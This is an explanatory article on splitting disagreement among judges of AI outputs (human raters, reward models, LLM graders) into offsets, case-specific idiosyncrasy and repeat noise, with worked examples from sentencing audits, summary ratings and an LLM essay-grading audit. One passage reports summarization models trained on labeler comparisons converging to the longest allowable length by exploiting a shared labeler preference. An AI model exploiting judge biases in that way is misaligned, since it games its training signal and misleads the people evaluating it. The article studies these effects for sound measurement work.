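# Judge offsets and case-specific disagreement in AI reward and evaluation signals

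## How disagreement between judges is split into parts

Developers of AI systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones, both to evaluate a finished system and to train the next. When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, a program can mark the output. No such program exists for summaries, essays, advice and most conversation, so developers rely on judges. A judge is anyone or anything that scores or compares AI outputs, and three kinds are common. Human labelers rate outputs or pick the better of two. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on such human preferences to give any response a numerical score. An LLM grader is a general-purpose large language model, like those behind chatbots, that receives an output with scoring instructions and returns a score or a verdict.

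Judges of every kind disagree about the same outputs in different ways. One labeler gives everything a point more than her colleagues. Another is no more generous on average but marks down any answer that contains a joke. A third gives the same text 6 on Monday and 4 on Thursday. A raw agreement rate combines these differences, although they affect rankings, training signals and the value of a second opinion in quite different ways. Separating them takes a modest amount of statistics, most of it borrowed from educational testing.

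### A score as a sum

Call the thing under judgment a case: usually one response to one prompt. The standard model writes each score as a sum of five terms:

*score = overall mean + case quality + judge offset + idiosyncrasy + repeat noise*

The overall mean is the average score over all judges and cases. Case quality is how far the judges' average score for a case is above or below that mean. It reflects whatever the judges agree on, whether or not they are right. The offset, also called leniency, severity or level noise in the literature, is how far a judge's scores are above or below those of other judges on average. Idiosyncrasy, also called judge-by-case interaction or stable pattern noise, is the part of a judge's score that depends on the particular case and remains after subtracting the offset and case quality. It includes the points that the joke-hating labeler takes off. Repeat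 noise, or occasion noise, is the variation when the same judge scores the same case again.

The split comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI evaluation, presents it as a matter of sampling. The score that a response gets from this judge on this day is one draw from all the scores that other judges on other days might have given, and it is dependable only so far as it generalizes to them. Each source of variation has its own variance, and because the sources are independent the variances add. An analyst first estimates them from a trial set of scores, then works out how many judges and cases a planned evaluation needs. (When several AI systems answer the same prompts the model gains further terms, among them a system-by-judge interaction.)

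### Three judges, four answers

Judges A, B and C each score the same four answers. Every judge scores every case, which makes this a crossed design.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Judge's mean | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| Judge B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Judge C | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Answer's mean | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | |
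| Case quality | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |

The predicted score for each cell is the overall mean of 5 plus the answer's quality and the judge's offset. For A on answer 1, the prediction is 5 + 0 + 1 = 6. A gave 7, which leaves a remainder of +1. The same subtraction in all twelve cells gives remainders of +1, −1, +1, −1 for A, the same for B, and −2, +2, −2, +2 for C.

Summing the squared deviations for each part shows how much it contributes. The squared distances of the twelve scores from 5 add up to 38. Case quality accounts for 6 of that (0, 0, 1 and 1, each counted for three judges), offsets for 8 (1, 1 and 0, each counted for four answers) and the remainders for 24. The three parts add up to the full 38 because the deviations of each kind sum to zero, which makes the cross terms zero.

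Judges A and B differ by two points on every answer, but both rank the answers 3, 1, 2, 4. Judge C's mean score equals the panel's, so someone who checked only for leniency would find nothing wrong. But C ranks the answers 2, 4, 3, 1, and C's scores correlate with A's at −0.8.

A judge's remainders depend on the other judges on the panel. A and B differ only in level, but each still has remainders of one point because C's scores shift the answers' means. If C is removed, the idiosyncrasy of A and B falls to zero. The remainders also can't be used to determine who is right, since C may be careless or may be the only one of the three who checked the facts.

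The shares also describe only these twelve scores. Three judges with no true difference in leniency would still have unequal means by chance, so an estimate for the wider population of judges needs a correction. The method that Stanford AIMS Lab describes divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (two for judges, six for the remainder), subtracts the remainder's result from the judges' result, and divides the difference by the number of cases. Here 8/2 and 24/6 are both 4, so the estimated variance of offsets is zero. Case-specific disagreement this large could produce offsets of +1 and −1 by chance, so an offset measured on a handful of cases is weak evidence about the judge.

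### What cancels in a comparison

A and B rank the answers the same way because anything a judge adds equally to two scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A puts answer 1 ahead of answer 2 by 7 − 5 = 2 points, and B by 5 − 3 = 2. C's difference is 3 − 7 = −4, and correcting for leniency will not bring it closer to the others, since C has no leniency to correct. Idiosyncrasy and repeat noise do not cancel. Both scores contribute their own idiosyncrasy and noise to the difference, so if these are independent from case to case, their variance in the difference is double their variance in a single score.

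The rule holds only when the same judge scores both answers. If A scores answer 4 and B scores answer 2, answer 4 wins by 4 to 3, although both judges rate answer 2 one point higher than answer 4. The rule also doesn't help when scores are compared with a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 5, A passes three answers and B passes two. In the theory's terms, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, a lenient judge reduces absolute generalizability (the level of a score) but does not affect relative generalizability (the ranking).

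Judges also differ in scale use, which is how widely they spread their scores rather than where the scores are centered. Subtracting one of a judge's scores from another removes a constant offset, but if the judge doubles every gap, the difference is still doubled. This does not change that judge's own ranking, but it gives the judge's scores more influence in an average with other judges. Subtracting scores also treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the scale that way, and models for ordered ratings, such as the many-facet Rasch model, do not assume equal steps.

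Averaging across judges reduces some of the disagreement that remains after subtracting each judge's offset. When *n* independent judges all score every case, the variances that idiosyncrasy and repeat noise contribute to the average each fall to 1/*n* of their single-judge values. Asking one judge *n* times is cheaper, but it reduces only the repeat noise. That judge's idiosyncrasy, such as a tendency to score answer 1 low, remains in the average in full.

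### What it takes to measure each part

A judge's offset can be measured only if judges score the same cases or there is some other reason to think their cases are comparable. If each judge scores different cases, a harsh judge with good answers and a mild judge with weak ones can produce the same average, and no calculation on the scores can separate harshness from answer quality. A crossed design, in which every judge scores every case, removes this ambiguity. Partial overlap can too, if the shared cases link all the judges, directly or through other judges.

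Courts offer the main alternative, since judges there seldom share cases but are often assigned them at random. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* uses the fact that, given enough cases, random assignment makes judges' caseloads roughly comparable, so a gap between their average sentences can reflect the judges rather than the defendants. Anderson, Kling and Stith also compared caseloads, and estimated the expected difference between two typical US federal judges at about 17 percent of average sentence length in 1986–87 and about 11 percent in 1988–93, after federal sentencing guidelines were introduced. Such studies can measure only offsets, because no two judges sentence the same defendant and there is no way to check whether they would have ranked defendants differently.

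Detecting idiosyncrasy therefore requires several judges to score the same case, but one score from each isn't enough to separate it from repeat noise. For example, C's remainder on answer 1 is −2. C may dislike that answer and would mark it down every time, or C may have been tired. The score is consistent with idiosyncrasy of −2 and no repeat noise, repeat noise of −2 and no idiosyncrasy, or any other pair of numbers that adds up to −2. With one score per cell, the two are "perfectly confounded", as Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, so the remainder of 24 in the table combines both.

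Having the judges score the cases again separates idiosyncrasy from repeat noise. If C gives 3, 7, 4, 6 a second time, the pattern is C's own, but if C gives 6, 4, 7, 4, most of it was noise. The spread between repeated scores in the same cell estimates the variance of repeat noise. With two scores per cell, the remainders of the cell averages contain the variance of idiosyncrasy plus half the variance of repeat noise, so the analyst subtracts that half to estimate idiosyncrasy.

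For machine judges, what counts as a repeat is partly a choice. A reward model ordinarily returns the same number for the same text, so its repeat noise is zero and its whole remainder is idiosyncrasy. LLM graders usually have some randomness in their verdicts, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends turning it off when scoring by setting the "temperature" to zero. Even then, a model's responses vary with the format of the prompt, so a grader that gives the same score on every repeat may still change its score when someone rewords the instructions. That variation counts as idiosyncrasy of the particular judge-and-prompt pair if the user regards the wording as part of the judge, and as repeat noise otherwise.

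None of these designs can detect shared error, which is a mistake that all the judges in a panel make in the same direction. If every score in the table were two points higher, the overall mean would rise to 7, but every offset, quality and remainder would stay the same. An offset of zero, like C's, means that a judge is as lenient as the rest of the panel, which may be far too lenient. Shared error can also be specific to particular cases. If all three judges overrate answer 3 because it is long and confident, the excess is counted in case quality as if it were merit. The cancellation rule doesn't remove this excess either, because the judges have added it to one answer and not to the other.

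Stanford AIMS Lab lists position bias (a preference for the response that comes first), length preference and self-preference among the systematic errors of LLM judges. A biased judge can be perfectly reliable, and two judges that agree closely may have the same bias. Swapping the order of two responses can reveal position bias, because an affected judge will contradict its earlier verdict. Detecting errors in general requires a standard from outside the panel. An anchor set provides this standard with a fixed set of cases and trusted human scores, which are used to measure and correct a judge's offset. The human scores must be free of the error being corrected, or the correction will reproduce it.

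### *Noise* and the sentencing audit

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a popular book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, state the book's two formulas while applying them to radiation oncology:

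*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

*system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²*

Bias here is the average error, and measuring it requires the true answer. System noise is the spread of different judges' scores for the same case, which can be measured without the true answer. Level noise is the standard deviation of the judges' offsets. Pattern noise is the rest of the disagreement, including occasion noise, so it corresponds to the fused remainder and not to idiosyncrasy alone.

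In the three-judge table, dividing each sum of squares by the number of scores, 12, gives a level noise squared of 8/12, or 0.67, and a pattern noise squared of 24/12, or 2. System noise squared is their sum, 2.67. The standard deviations for level, pattern and system noise are therefore 0.82, 1.41 and 1.63 points. The calculation leaves out the sum of squares for cases, 6, because it measures differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

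The book's central example is an audit of US federal judges that Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues carried out for a federal research program on sentencing and reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981). Between September and November 1979, professional interviewers visited 264 active district judges and showed each one sixteen hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud. Seven facts described each case, including the offender's age, record and role, the plea and the sum of money involved. The judges could combine prison time, supervised time and a fine as they liked, and the interviewers asked for the sentence the offender should actually serve. The analysis covers 208 of the judges. As in the three-judge table, each judge gave one sentence per case.

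The judges were far apart. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that they agreed unanimously on prison in only three of the sixteen cases, and that in a case with an average term of 1.1 years one judge chose fifteen. Clancy and colleagues split the variance separately for each kind of decision, with these results:

| Decision | Case | Judge (offset) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
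| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Overall severity | 20% | 65% | 15% |

With the same judges and the same cases, the offset's share ranges from 10 to 65 percent depending on the scale, so it reflects the scale as much as the judges. The last row is an extreme example because the researchers built that index from each judge's own ratings of how severe various sentences are. If judges disagree about how severe a three-year prison sentence is, that disagreement appears as an offset.

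The case accounts for the largest share of the variation in prison terms. Of the disagreement between judges, 21 points are offset and 34 are remainder, so the offset, which is what people usually mean when they call a judge harsh, is the smaller part. The article's figures imply that the remainder for prison terms contains only judge-by-case variation and repeat noise. The case line has fifteen degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of cases, so it already includes every average difference between cases. That includes the effects of interactions among the facts of a case, which the article describes as part of the remainder.

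Clancy and colleagues recognize inconsistency within a judge as a separate form of disparity but did not measure it, and they note that their figures probably understate the total as a result. Their design can still partly separate this repeat noise from stable opinion, because the same facts recur across cases. For example, each judge saw eight robbery cases, so consistent harshness on robbery would show up. Interactions between the judge and six such facts account for 22.8 of the remainder's 34 points, or two thirds, and about half of that (11.7 points) comes from the contrast between robbery and fraud. If the remainder were pure repeat noise, these interactions would account for only about 40 percent of it by chance, which is their share of its degrees of freedom. A good part of the remainder must therefore be stable opinion about what makes a crime serious.

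Judges' attitudes and region also helped explain their offsets. In a subsample of 116 judges, these factors explained about 40 percent of the variance in a judge's average prison term. Judges who valued incapacitation as a goal gave longer terms, as did conservatives and Southerners. Splitting the variance into parts doesn't settle whether this kind of disagreement is noise, in the sense of something to get rid of.

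One of the book's figures does not match the source article. SuperSummary's study guide to *Noise* gives the book's mean sentence as seven years, which matches the article's 84 months, and the standard deviation as 3.4 years. But the article's sums of squares, 23,916 for judges and 37,985 for the remainder, imply a typical spread within a case of about 4.3 years, which breaks down into level noise of 2.7 years and pattern noise of 3.4. The book may have averaged the sixteen cases' separate standard deviations, which would give a lower number than pooling the squares. The conclusion is the same either way. The researchers also warn that hypothetical cases described in seven facts indicate disagreement but do not precisely measure disparity in real sentences.

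An earlier study for the Federal Judicial Center found that very few federal judges in the Second Circuit were consistently severe or consistently lenient. Almost all were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others.

Later researchers have kept the book's terms but not always its formulas, so a percentage for "level" or "pattern" noise is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1 percent of disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. But they measured disagreement as the absolute difference between a review's score and the application's average score. A reviewer who always scores a point too high looks the same on this measure as one who always scores a point too low, so the reviewers'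 share could be small even if offsets caused much of the disagreement.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, applied the audit to AI, treating annotators as the judges and test questions as the cases. They define level noise as the book does, as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. For pattern noise, they began with the standard deviation of the questions' average labels, which measures differences between cases. As they point out, annotators who agreed perfectly that 60 of 100 sentences were plausible and 40 were not would still score 0.49 on it. Their replacement measures how much the spread of labels within a question varies from question to question. This is also flawed, because it would be zero if the annotators split evenly on every question. The practical result, which does not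 depend on either formula, is that changing whose labels served as the correct answers changed the estimated performance of people by almost 10 percent in some cases, and that of ChatGPT by more than 4 percent.

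## Human raters scoring AI-written summaries

When OpenAI trained language models to summarize text in 2020, it hired its own raters, gave them a written rubric, compared their judgments with its researchers' and discussed difficult cases with them. The raters still differed a good deal. OpenAI published their scores, and two measurement specialists later reanalyzed some of them with the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work. Severity is the offset with its sign reversed.

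### The many-facet Rasch model

The sum of five terms treats all the steps on a rating scale as equal. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, drops that assumption and predicts the odds that a rater will choose one score over the score below it. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give its basic form, which for summaries reads:

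*log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = case quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k*

The log-odds, measured in logits, are the natural logarithm of one score's probability divided by the other's. At zero logits, the two scores are equally likely.

Case quality is how good the summary is. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion. If raters mark the same summaries lower for coverage than for coherence, coverage is more difficult. Rater severity lowers the log-odds of the higher of two adjacent scores by the same amount on every summary and criterion. Each step between scores has its own threshold, which is the extra difficulty of reaching score *k* from the score below it.

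Suppose a lenient rater has a severity of −0.5 and a strict one +0.5, which puts them one logit apart. They use a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 for score 2 and +1 for score 3, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For a summary of quality 0, the lenient rater's log-odds of giving 3 rather than 2 are 0 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the strict rater's are −1.5. That makes the odds 0.61 and 0.22, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio is the same at the other step and for any other summary. The effect on the scores is not:

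| Summary and rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0, lenient rater | 12% | 55% | 33% | 2.21 |
| Quality 0, strict rater | 33% | 55% | 12% | 1.79 |
| Quality 3, lenient rater | under 1% | 8% | 92% | 2.92 |
| Quality 3, strict rater | 1% | 18% | 81% | 2.81 |

The gap between the raters' average scores shrinks from 0.42 points to 0.11 for excellent summaries, because neither rater can give a score above 3. Subtracting 0.42 from all of the lenient rater's scores would therefore overcorrect her scores for the best summaries.

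The thresholds can also describe how a rater uses the scale. Centrality is a rater's tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, and extremity is the tendency to use the ends. If each rater has her own thresholds, a central rater's are far apart, because it takes a very good or very bad summary to move her off the middle. A rater of severity 0 gives the middle score to a summary of quality 0 about 58 percent of the time if her thresholds are −1 and +1, and about 91 percent of the time if they are −3 and +3. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds is therefore an index of her centrality.

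### Fifteen raters and nineteen systems

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters scored the news summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used 6,312 of these ratings, which 15 raters gave to summaries from 19 sources. Most of the sources were language models trained in different ways. The others were the human-written reference summaries and a baseline called lead-3, the first three sentences of the article.

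Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters. In OpenAI's 2020 code and data release, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, each record holds one worker's four scores for one summary. If the 6,312 ratings are records of this kind, about 6 percent of the summaries had a second rater. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large gaps more than small ones. For the 371 summaries, it was .50 for accuracy, .48 for coverage, .47 for overall quality and .31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low figures to skew, because most raters gave many 7s.

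The accuracy scores also suggest that some disagreement is specific to the summary being rated. Two raters gave the same score 68.5 percent of the time, differed by exactly one point only about 9 percent of the time, and differed by two or more points 22.6 percent of the time. A constant difference in severity would more naturally produce many small gaps. OpenAI's rubric caps accuracy at 5 for any summary that contains an unsupported statement, so a rater who catches an error should give at most a 5 where a colleague who missed it gives a 7. Adjusting for severity will not remove this kind of disagreement.

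Most of the 15 raters had severities close to zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also strongly favored the middle of the scale when scoring many of the systems. The three severe raters' raw scores do not cluster at 7 as the other raters' scores do.

T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries, was the best model on raw averages, scoring between the human references and lead-3. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries came second, and OpenAI's human-feedback model of the same size came third. After the Rasch adjustment, OpenAI's model and a 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model ranked above all the other models and the human references. T5 and the 6.7-billion-parameter news-trained model came next. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare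 because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh or central ones. They found that the larger human-feedback model's raters had scored it severely.

### Why the ranking moved

Constant severity should have had little effect on the raw ranking. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, most raters scored all nineteen summaries of each article they took on, so their offsets should largely cancel. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of generative AI in teams' creative decisions, for example, four raters scored all 148 submissions. Their averages ran from 3.05 to 5.36, yet correcting for their severity left the teams' scores unchanged. The summary data cannot have been as complete, because 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles is only about ten per article. But if the design was close to what Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe, something besides constant severity must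 have moved the human-feedback models to the top.

Some of the change in rankings came from converting raw scores to logits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a Rasch-type model with no rater terms, and this alone moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Logits stretch the top of the scale, where raw scores bunch up, so a system with many near-perfect summaries can gain on one with more even scores without any correction for rater severity.

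A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the many-facet model separately for each system. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, because raising every summary's quality and every rater's severity by one logit leaves the predicted scores unchanged. This is harmless within one analysis, where all the summaries shift together. But the researchers ran nineteen analyses, and each rater's severity could change from one to the next. If one system's summaries come out a logit better than another's, the difference may be in the summaries' quality or in the raters' severity, and it is impossible to tell which from that system's scores alone. A joint model with the system as a further facet would have supplied a common zero, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one and could not estimate it from these data.

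Fitting each system separately also discards most of the links between raters. A rater's nineteen scores for one article go into nineteen different analyses, and within each analysis only summaries scored by two raters allow a direct comparison of their severity. There are 371 such summaries, or about twenty per system, to link as many as fifteen raters. Without that overlap, distinguishing a harsh rater from one who received worse summaries requires assuming that different raters received equally good summaries on average.

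The same rater's severity also differed from system to system, which testing specialists call differential rater functioning. *Rater effects*, a guest editorial, describes raters who are harsh or lenient depending on the group of examinees, the criterion or the type of task. This variation is idiosyncrasy, even when the software reports it as severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that facet models typically hold severity constant across the people being rated, which may be unrealistic, and newer models relax this assumption. But subtracting a rater's extra harshness toward one system assumes that the harshness was a mistake, when the rater may have been reacting to something the system does.

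Raters may have seemed severe toward the human-feedback model because many of them dislike summaries that leave things out. The human-feedback models had learned to summarize Reddit posts, and their news summaries were about half as long as those of the models trained on news. Stiennon and colleagues found that at similar lengths their 6.7-billion-parameter model nearly matched T5. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, reports that with length controlled the model's summaries also scored higher than the human references. Whether the raters' dislike is an error depends on how short a news summary ought to be, which a model of raters can't determine. Controlling for length and the Rasch adjustment both put the human-feedback model above the references, but only the Rasch adjustment puts it above T5.

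Length also affected training, in the other direction. For the training data, each labeler compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, so her general severity applied to both and canceled out. Labelers agreed with one another on 72 percent of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72 to 77 percent, as expected if pooling removes some idiosyncrasy and repeat noise. But pooling doesn't remove preferences that labelers share. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". Controlling for length cut the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones from 70 to 65 percent. When the training signal consists of comparisons, a policy can gain from a preference that most labelers share, but not from one labeler's general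 leniency.

### When to trust an adjusted ranking

Adjusting for rater severity is much easier to justify when the mix of raters changes between the things being compared. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer did all the scoring until late May, when a stricter colleague took over about half of each batch. The colleague scored 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. Scoring half of a batch would therefore lower its average by about 0.4, enough to offset most of the agent's improvement, which was 0.53 after adjusting for severity. The trend looked flat in the raw averages.

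Zhang and Esposito say that overlap between the reviewers is not enough to correct for differences in their severity. Each reviewer's severity must also stay constant over time, and the assignment of interviews within a batch must not depend on their difficulty. They also warn that severity can differ by type of failure, in which case a single correction could leave the firm repairing the wrong fault.

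When raters have no cases in common, researchers can add some. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes a medical skills exam at several sites, in which eight groups of examiners also scored the same set of videos. Group 5 looked the harshest by raw average. After researchers used the video scores to put all the groups on one scale, group 3 was the harshest, and the gap between the harshest and most lenient groups grew from 4.3 to 6.9 percentage points. Anchor sets for LLM graders work similarly.

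A good study design can make much of the correction unnecessary. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) drew thousands of simulated studies from nearly 140,000 professional ratings of machine translation. They checked how often a repeat study preserved the order of all the systems that the first had found significantly different. Giving one rater every system's translation of the same text roughly doubled that rate for English to German, compared with assigning translations freely. This design removes the rater's severity from the comparison, along with her reaction to the source text, such as strict views on style in one domain. Rescaling each rater's scores to a common mean and spread added only a modest gain, but it helped much more in studies where the assignment was uneven.

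Riley and colleagues' results also suggest how much raters' idiosyncrasies average out over cases. When two English–Chinese raters ranked the systems on a single document, their rank correlation was only 0.29. Over the roughly ninety documents they shared, it was 0.85. For a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Single ratings are therefore better for ranking systems, but they leave no second score for studying the raters.

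By these standards, the adjusted ranking of the summary systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Raters were only weakly linked within each system, and their severity varied across systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. Their severity estimates are more useful for deciding which raters to retrain, starting with rater 10. To rank the systems, it would be safer to compare them only where the same rater scored both on the same article, because the rater's severity then cancels out without a model.

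### Disagreement that remains after severity

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the Rasch model to study what remains in judges' scores after accounting for their severity. They used 1,600 news summaries from sixteen systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, and 17 open-weight LLMs with up to 14 billion parameters did the same. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the LLM scores. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far each judge's score was from the model's prediction, in either direction, and averaged these distances over the panel to get what they call residual hardness.

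People and LLMs agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of .37 between the two panels' quality estimates. They agreed much less about which summary-and-criterion pairs were hard, with a correlation of .15. Part of this gap is probably noise, because each human quality estimate uses 32 scores and each hardness estimate uses only eight. Averaging hardness over the four criteria raised the correlation to .28. The gap was larger between the experts and the LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters, with rank correlations of .69 on quality and .09 on hardness. Putting people and LLMs on one scale with a joint model made little difference.

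The two panels had trouble with different criteria. Cong and colleagues counted a pair as hard if it was above the median for its panel. On consistency, 75 percent of pairs were hard for the LLMs and 51 percent were hard for people. On coherence, 35 percent were hard for the LLMs and 57 percent for people. The researchers suggest that LLM judges may struggle with consistency because it requires checking claims against the article, while coherence leaves people more room to apply their own standards.

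However, a pair can count as hard even when the judges agree, because the model gives each summary a single quality score for all four criteria. If every LLM judge recognized that a well-written summary misstated its article, their consistency ratings would all fall below the model's prediction, and the pair would count as hard. In the human panel, hardness tracked disagreement closely, with rank correlations between −.83 and −.87 against a weighted measure of agreement. The correlations were weaker in the LLM panel, from −.37 to −.62, so the LLMs' trouble with consistency may be partly an effect of the single quality score.

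Cong and colleagues propose sending people the cases that are easy for them and hard for LLMs. A classifier that used the text of the article and summary, along with features such as length and the number of digits and negations, identified these cases only somewhat better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, which is too weak to route individual summaries reliably. The criterion being rated is a better guide to which cases people should get, at least for LLMs of this size. The gap on consistency was still 26 points when the researchers compared only the experts with the larger models.

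## LLM graders scoring student essays

In the sentencing audit and the summary ratings, hardly any judge scored the same case twice, so there was no way to separate a judge's stable reaction to a case from repeat noise. Few people would grade a thousand essays three times, and they would remember some of their first marks, but LLM graders can do it cheaply and start fresh each time. In an August 2026 audit, twelve LLMs from four providers graded 2,377 student essays at least three times each, for about $460 in usage fees. The auditor registered the main hypotheses before collecting the scores.

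The essays include 977 in Portuguese, which Brazilian students submitted to essay-correction websites that mark on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, the national school-leaving exam. The rest are in English and come from four sets in an essay-scoring competition, each with marks from two trained raters. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through and graded only the Portuguese essays.

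### What the repeats separate

For the Portuguese essays, every judge scored every essay three times, so each part of a score gets its own line:

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 117 points | 56.7% |
| Judge (offset) | 4,048 | 64 points | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay (idiosyncrasy) | 3,471 | 59 points | 14.3% |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 43 points | 7.8% |
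| Essay prompt | 836 | 29 points | 3.5% |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 16 points | 1.0% |

More than half of the variation comes from differences between the essays, which graders are meant to detect. Excluding the variation due to essays and prompts, offsets make up 42 percent of the remainder, judge-by-essay variation 36 percent and repeat noise 19 percent. The offset's share of disagreement is close to the 38 percent for prison terms among the federal judges. That study could only estimate how much of the remaining disagreement was stable. Here most of it clearly is, so a judge that scores an essay lower than the other judges do will usually do so again.

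### Offsets that a correlation cannot detect

On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point gap, each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56.

The two results are compatible because a correlation depends only on how far each score is from its own judge's mean. Suppose people give three essays 500, 600 and 700. A judge with Llama's offset and no other fault would give 530, 630 and 730, and one with Sonnet's would give 311, 411 and 511. All three sets of scores are −100, 0 and +100 from their means, so both judges correlate perfectly with the human scores. A correlation also doesn't detect differences in scale use, since a judge that halved every gap between scores would still correlate perfectly. Claude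 Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the twelve even though it marked 147 points too low.

Weighted kappa falls when a judge is harsh, but it also falls for other reasons. A kappa of .30 doesn't show whether the judge scores essays 30 points too high or 190 points too low.

Trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLMs do. On the English sets, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15 to 33 percent. The LLMs' offsets were still 8 to 15 times as spread out when the auditor compared standard deviations, which allows for eleven judges naturally producing a wider gap than two. Every LLM was harsher than the human raters on every English set, which is a shared error.

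A judge's offset depends on the instructions as well as the model. When the auditor reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from harsh to lenient stayed much the same (a rank correlation of .89), but it changed considerably when the auditor reworded the English rubric (.56).

### What anchor essays repair

A user with an anchor set can correct an offset by subtracting the average gap between the LLM's scores and the human ones. The auditor tested this on 400 essays not used as anchors, measuring the root mean squared error against the human scores. The error averaged 191 points without correction, 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with thirty and 160 with a hundred. Linear rescaling, which multiplies the scores by a constant and shifts them, reduced it to 154, but with this many anchors the auditor could not reliably distinguish that result from the simple shift's.

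More anchors would not have helped much. If *s* is the standard deviation of the human scores and *r* is the judge's correlation with them, the best possible linear rescaling leaves an error of

*s* √(1 − *r*²)

The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points and the average correlation is about .515, which gives a remaining error of 154 points once the offset is removed. The correlation is therefore a good guide to the size of that remaining error, though it can't be used to find the offset itself.

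Subtracting each judge's offset reduces the mean squared error from about 36,400 to 25,700, a drop of 29 percent. The audit's variance table suggests that most of the remaining error is shared by the whole panel, although the audit describes it as judge-specific disagreement. Each judge's score is an average of three repeats, so the variance peculiar to one judge (judge by essay, judge by prompt and a third of the repeat variance) comes to about 4,300, or a sixth of the remaining 25,700. Averaging all twelve corrected judges would therefore leave a root-mean-square error of roughly 147 points, not far below the 160 of a typical single judge.

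Some of this common error may be in the human scores, since the Portuguese essays have no second rater to check the scores against. The English sets have two trained raters. The best LLM judges' correlations with one of them ranged from .51 to .69, while the correlations between the two raters ranged from .62 to .77. On one set, the best LLM agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a more favorable result on Estonia's national exam, where LLM scores were about as accurate and consistent as those of human raters, in a workflow that leaves the final decision to people.

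### Pass marks

Amazon's Nova Lite marks the Portuguese essays 148 points low. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. A correction based on 100 anchor essays reduced these wrong fails to 10 percent but raised wrong passes from 1 percent to 16 percent, so Nova Lite still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. The auditor concluded that none of the twelve judges was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after correction.

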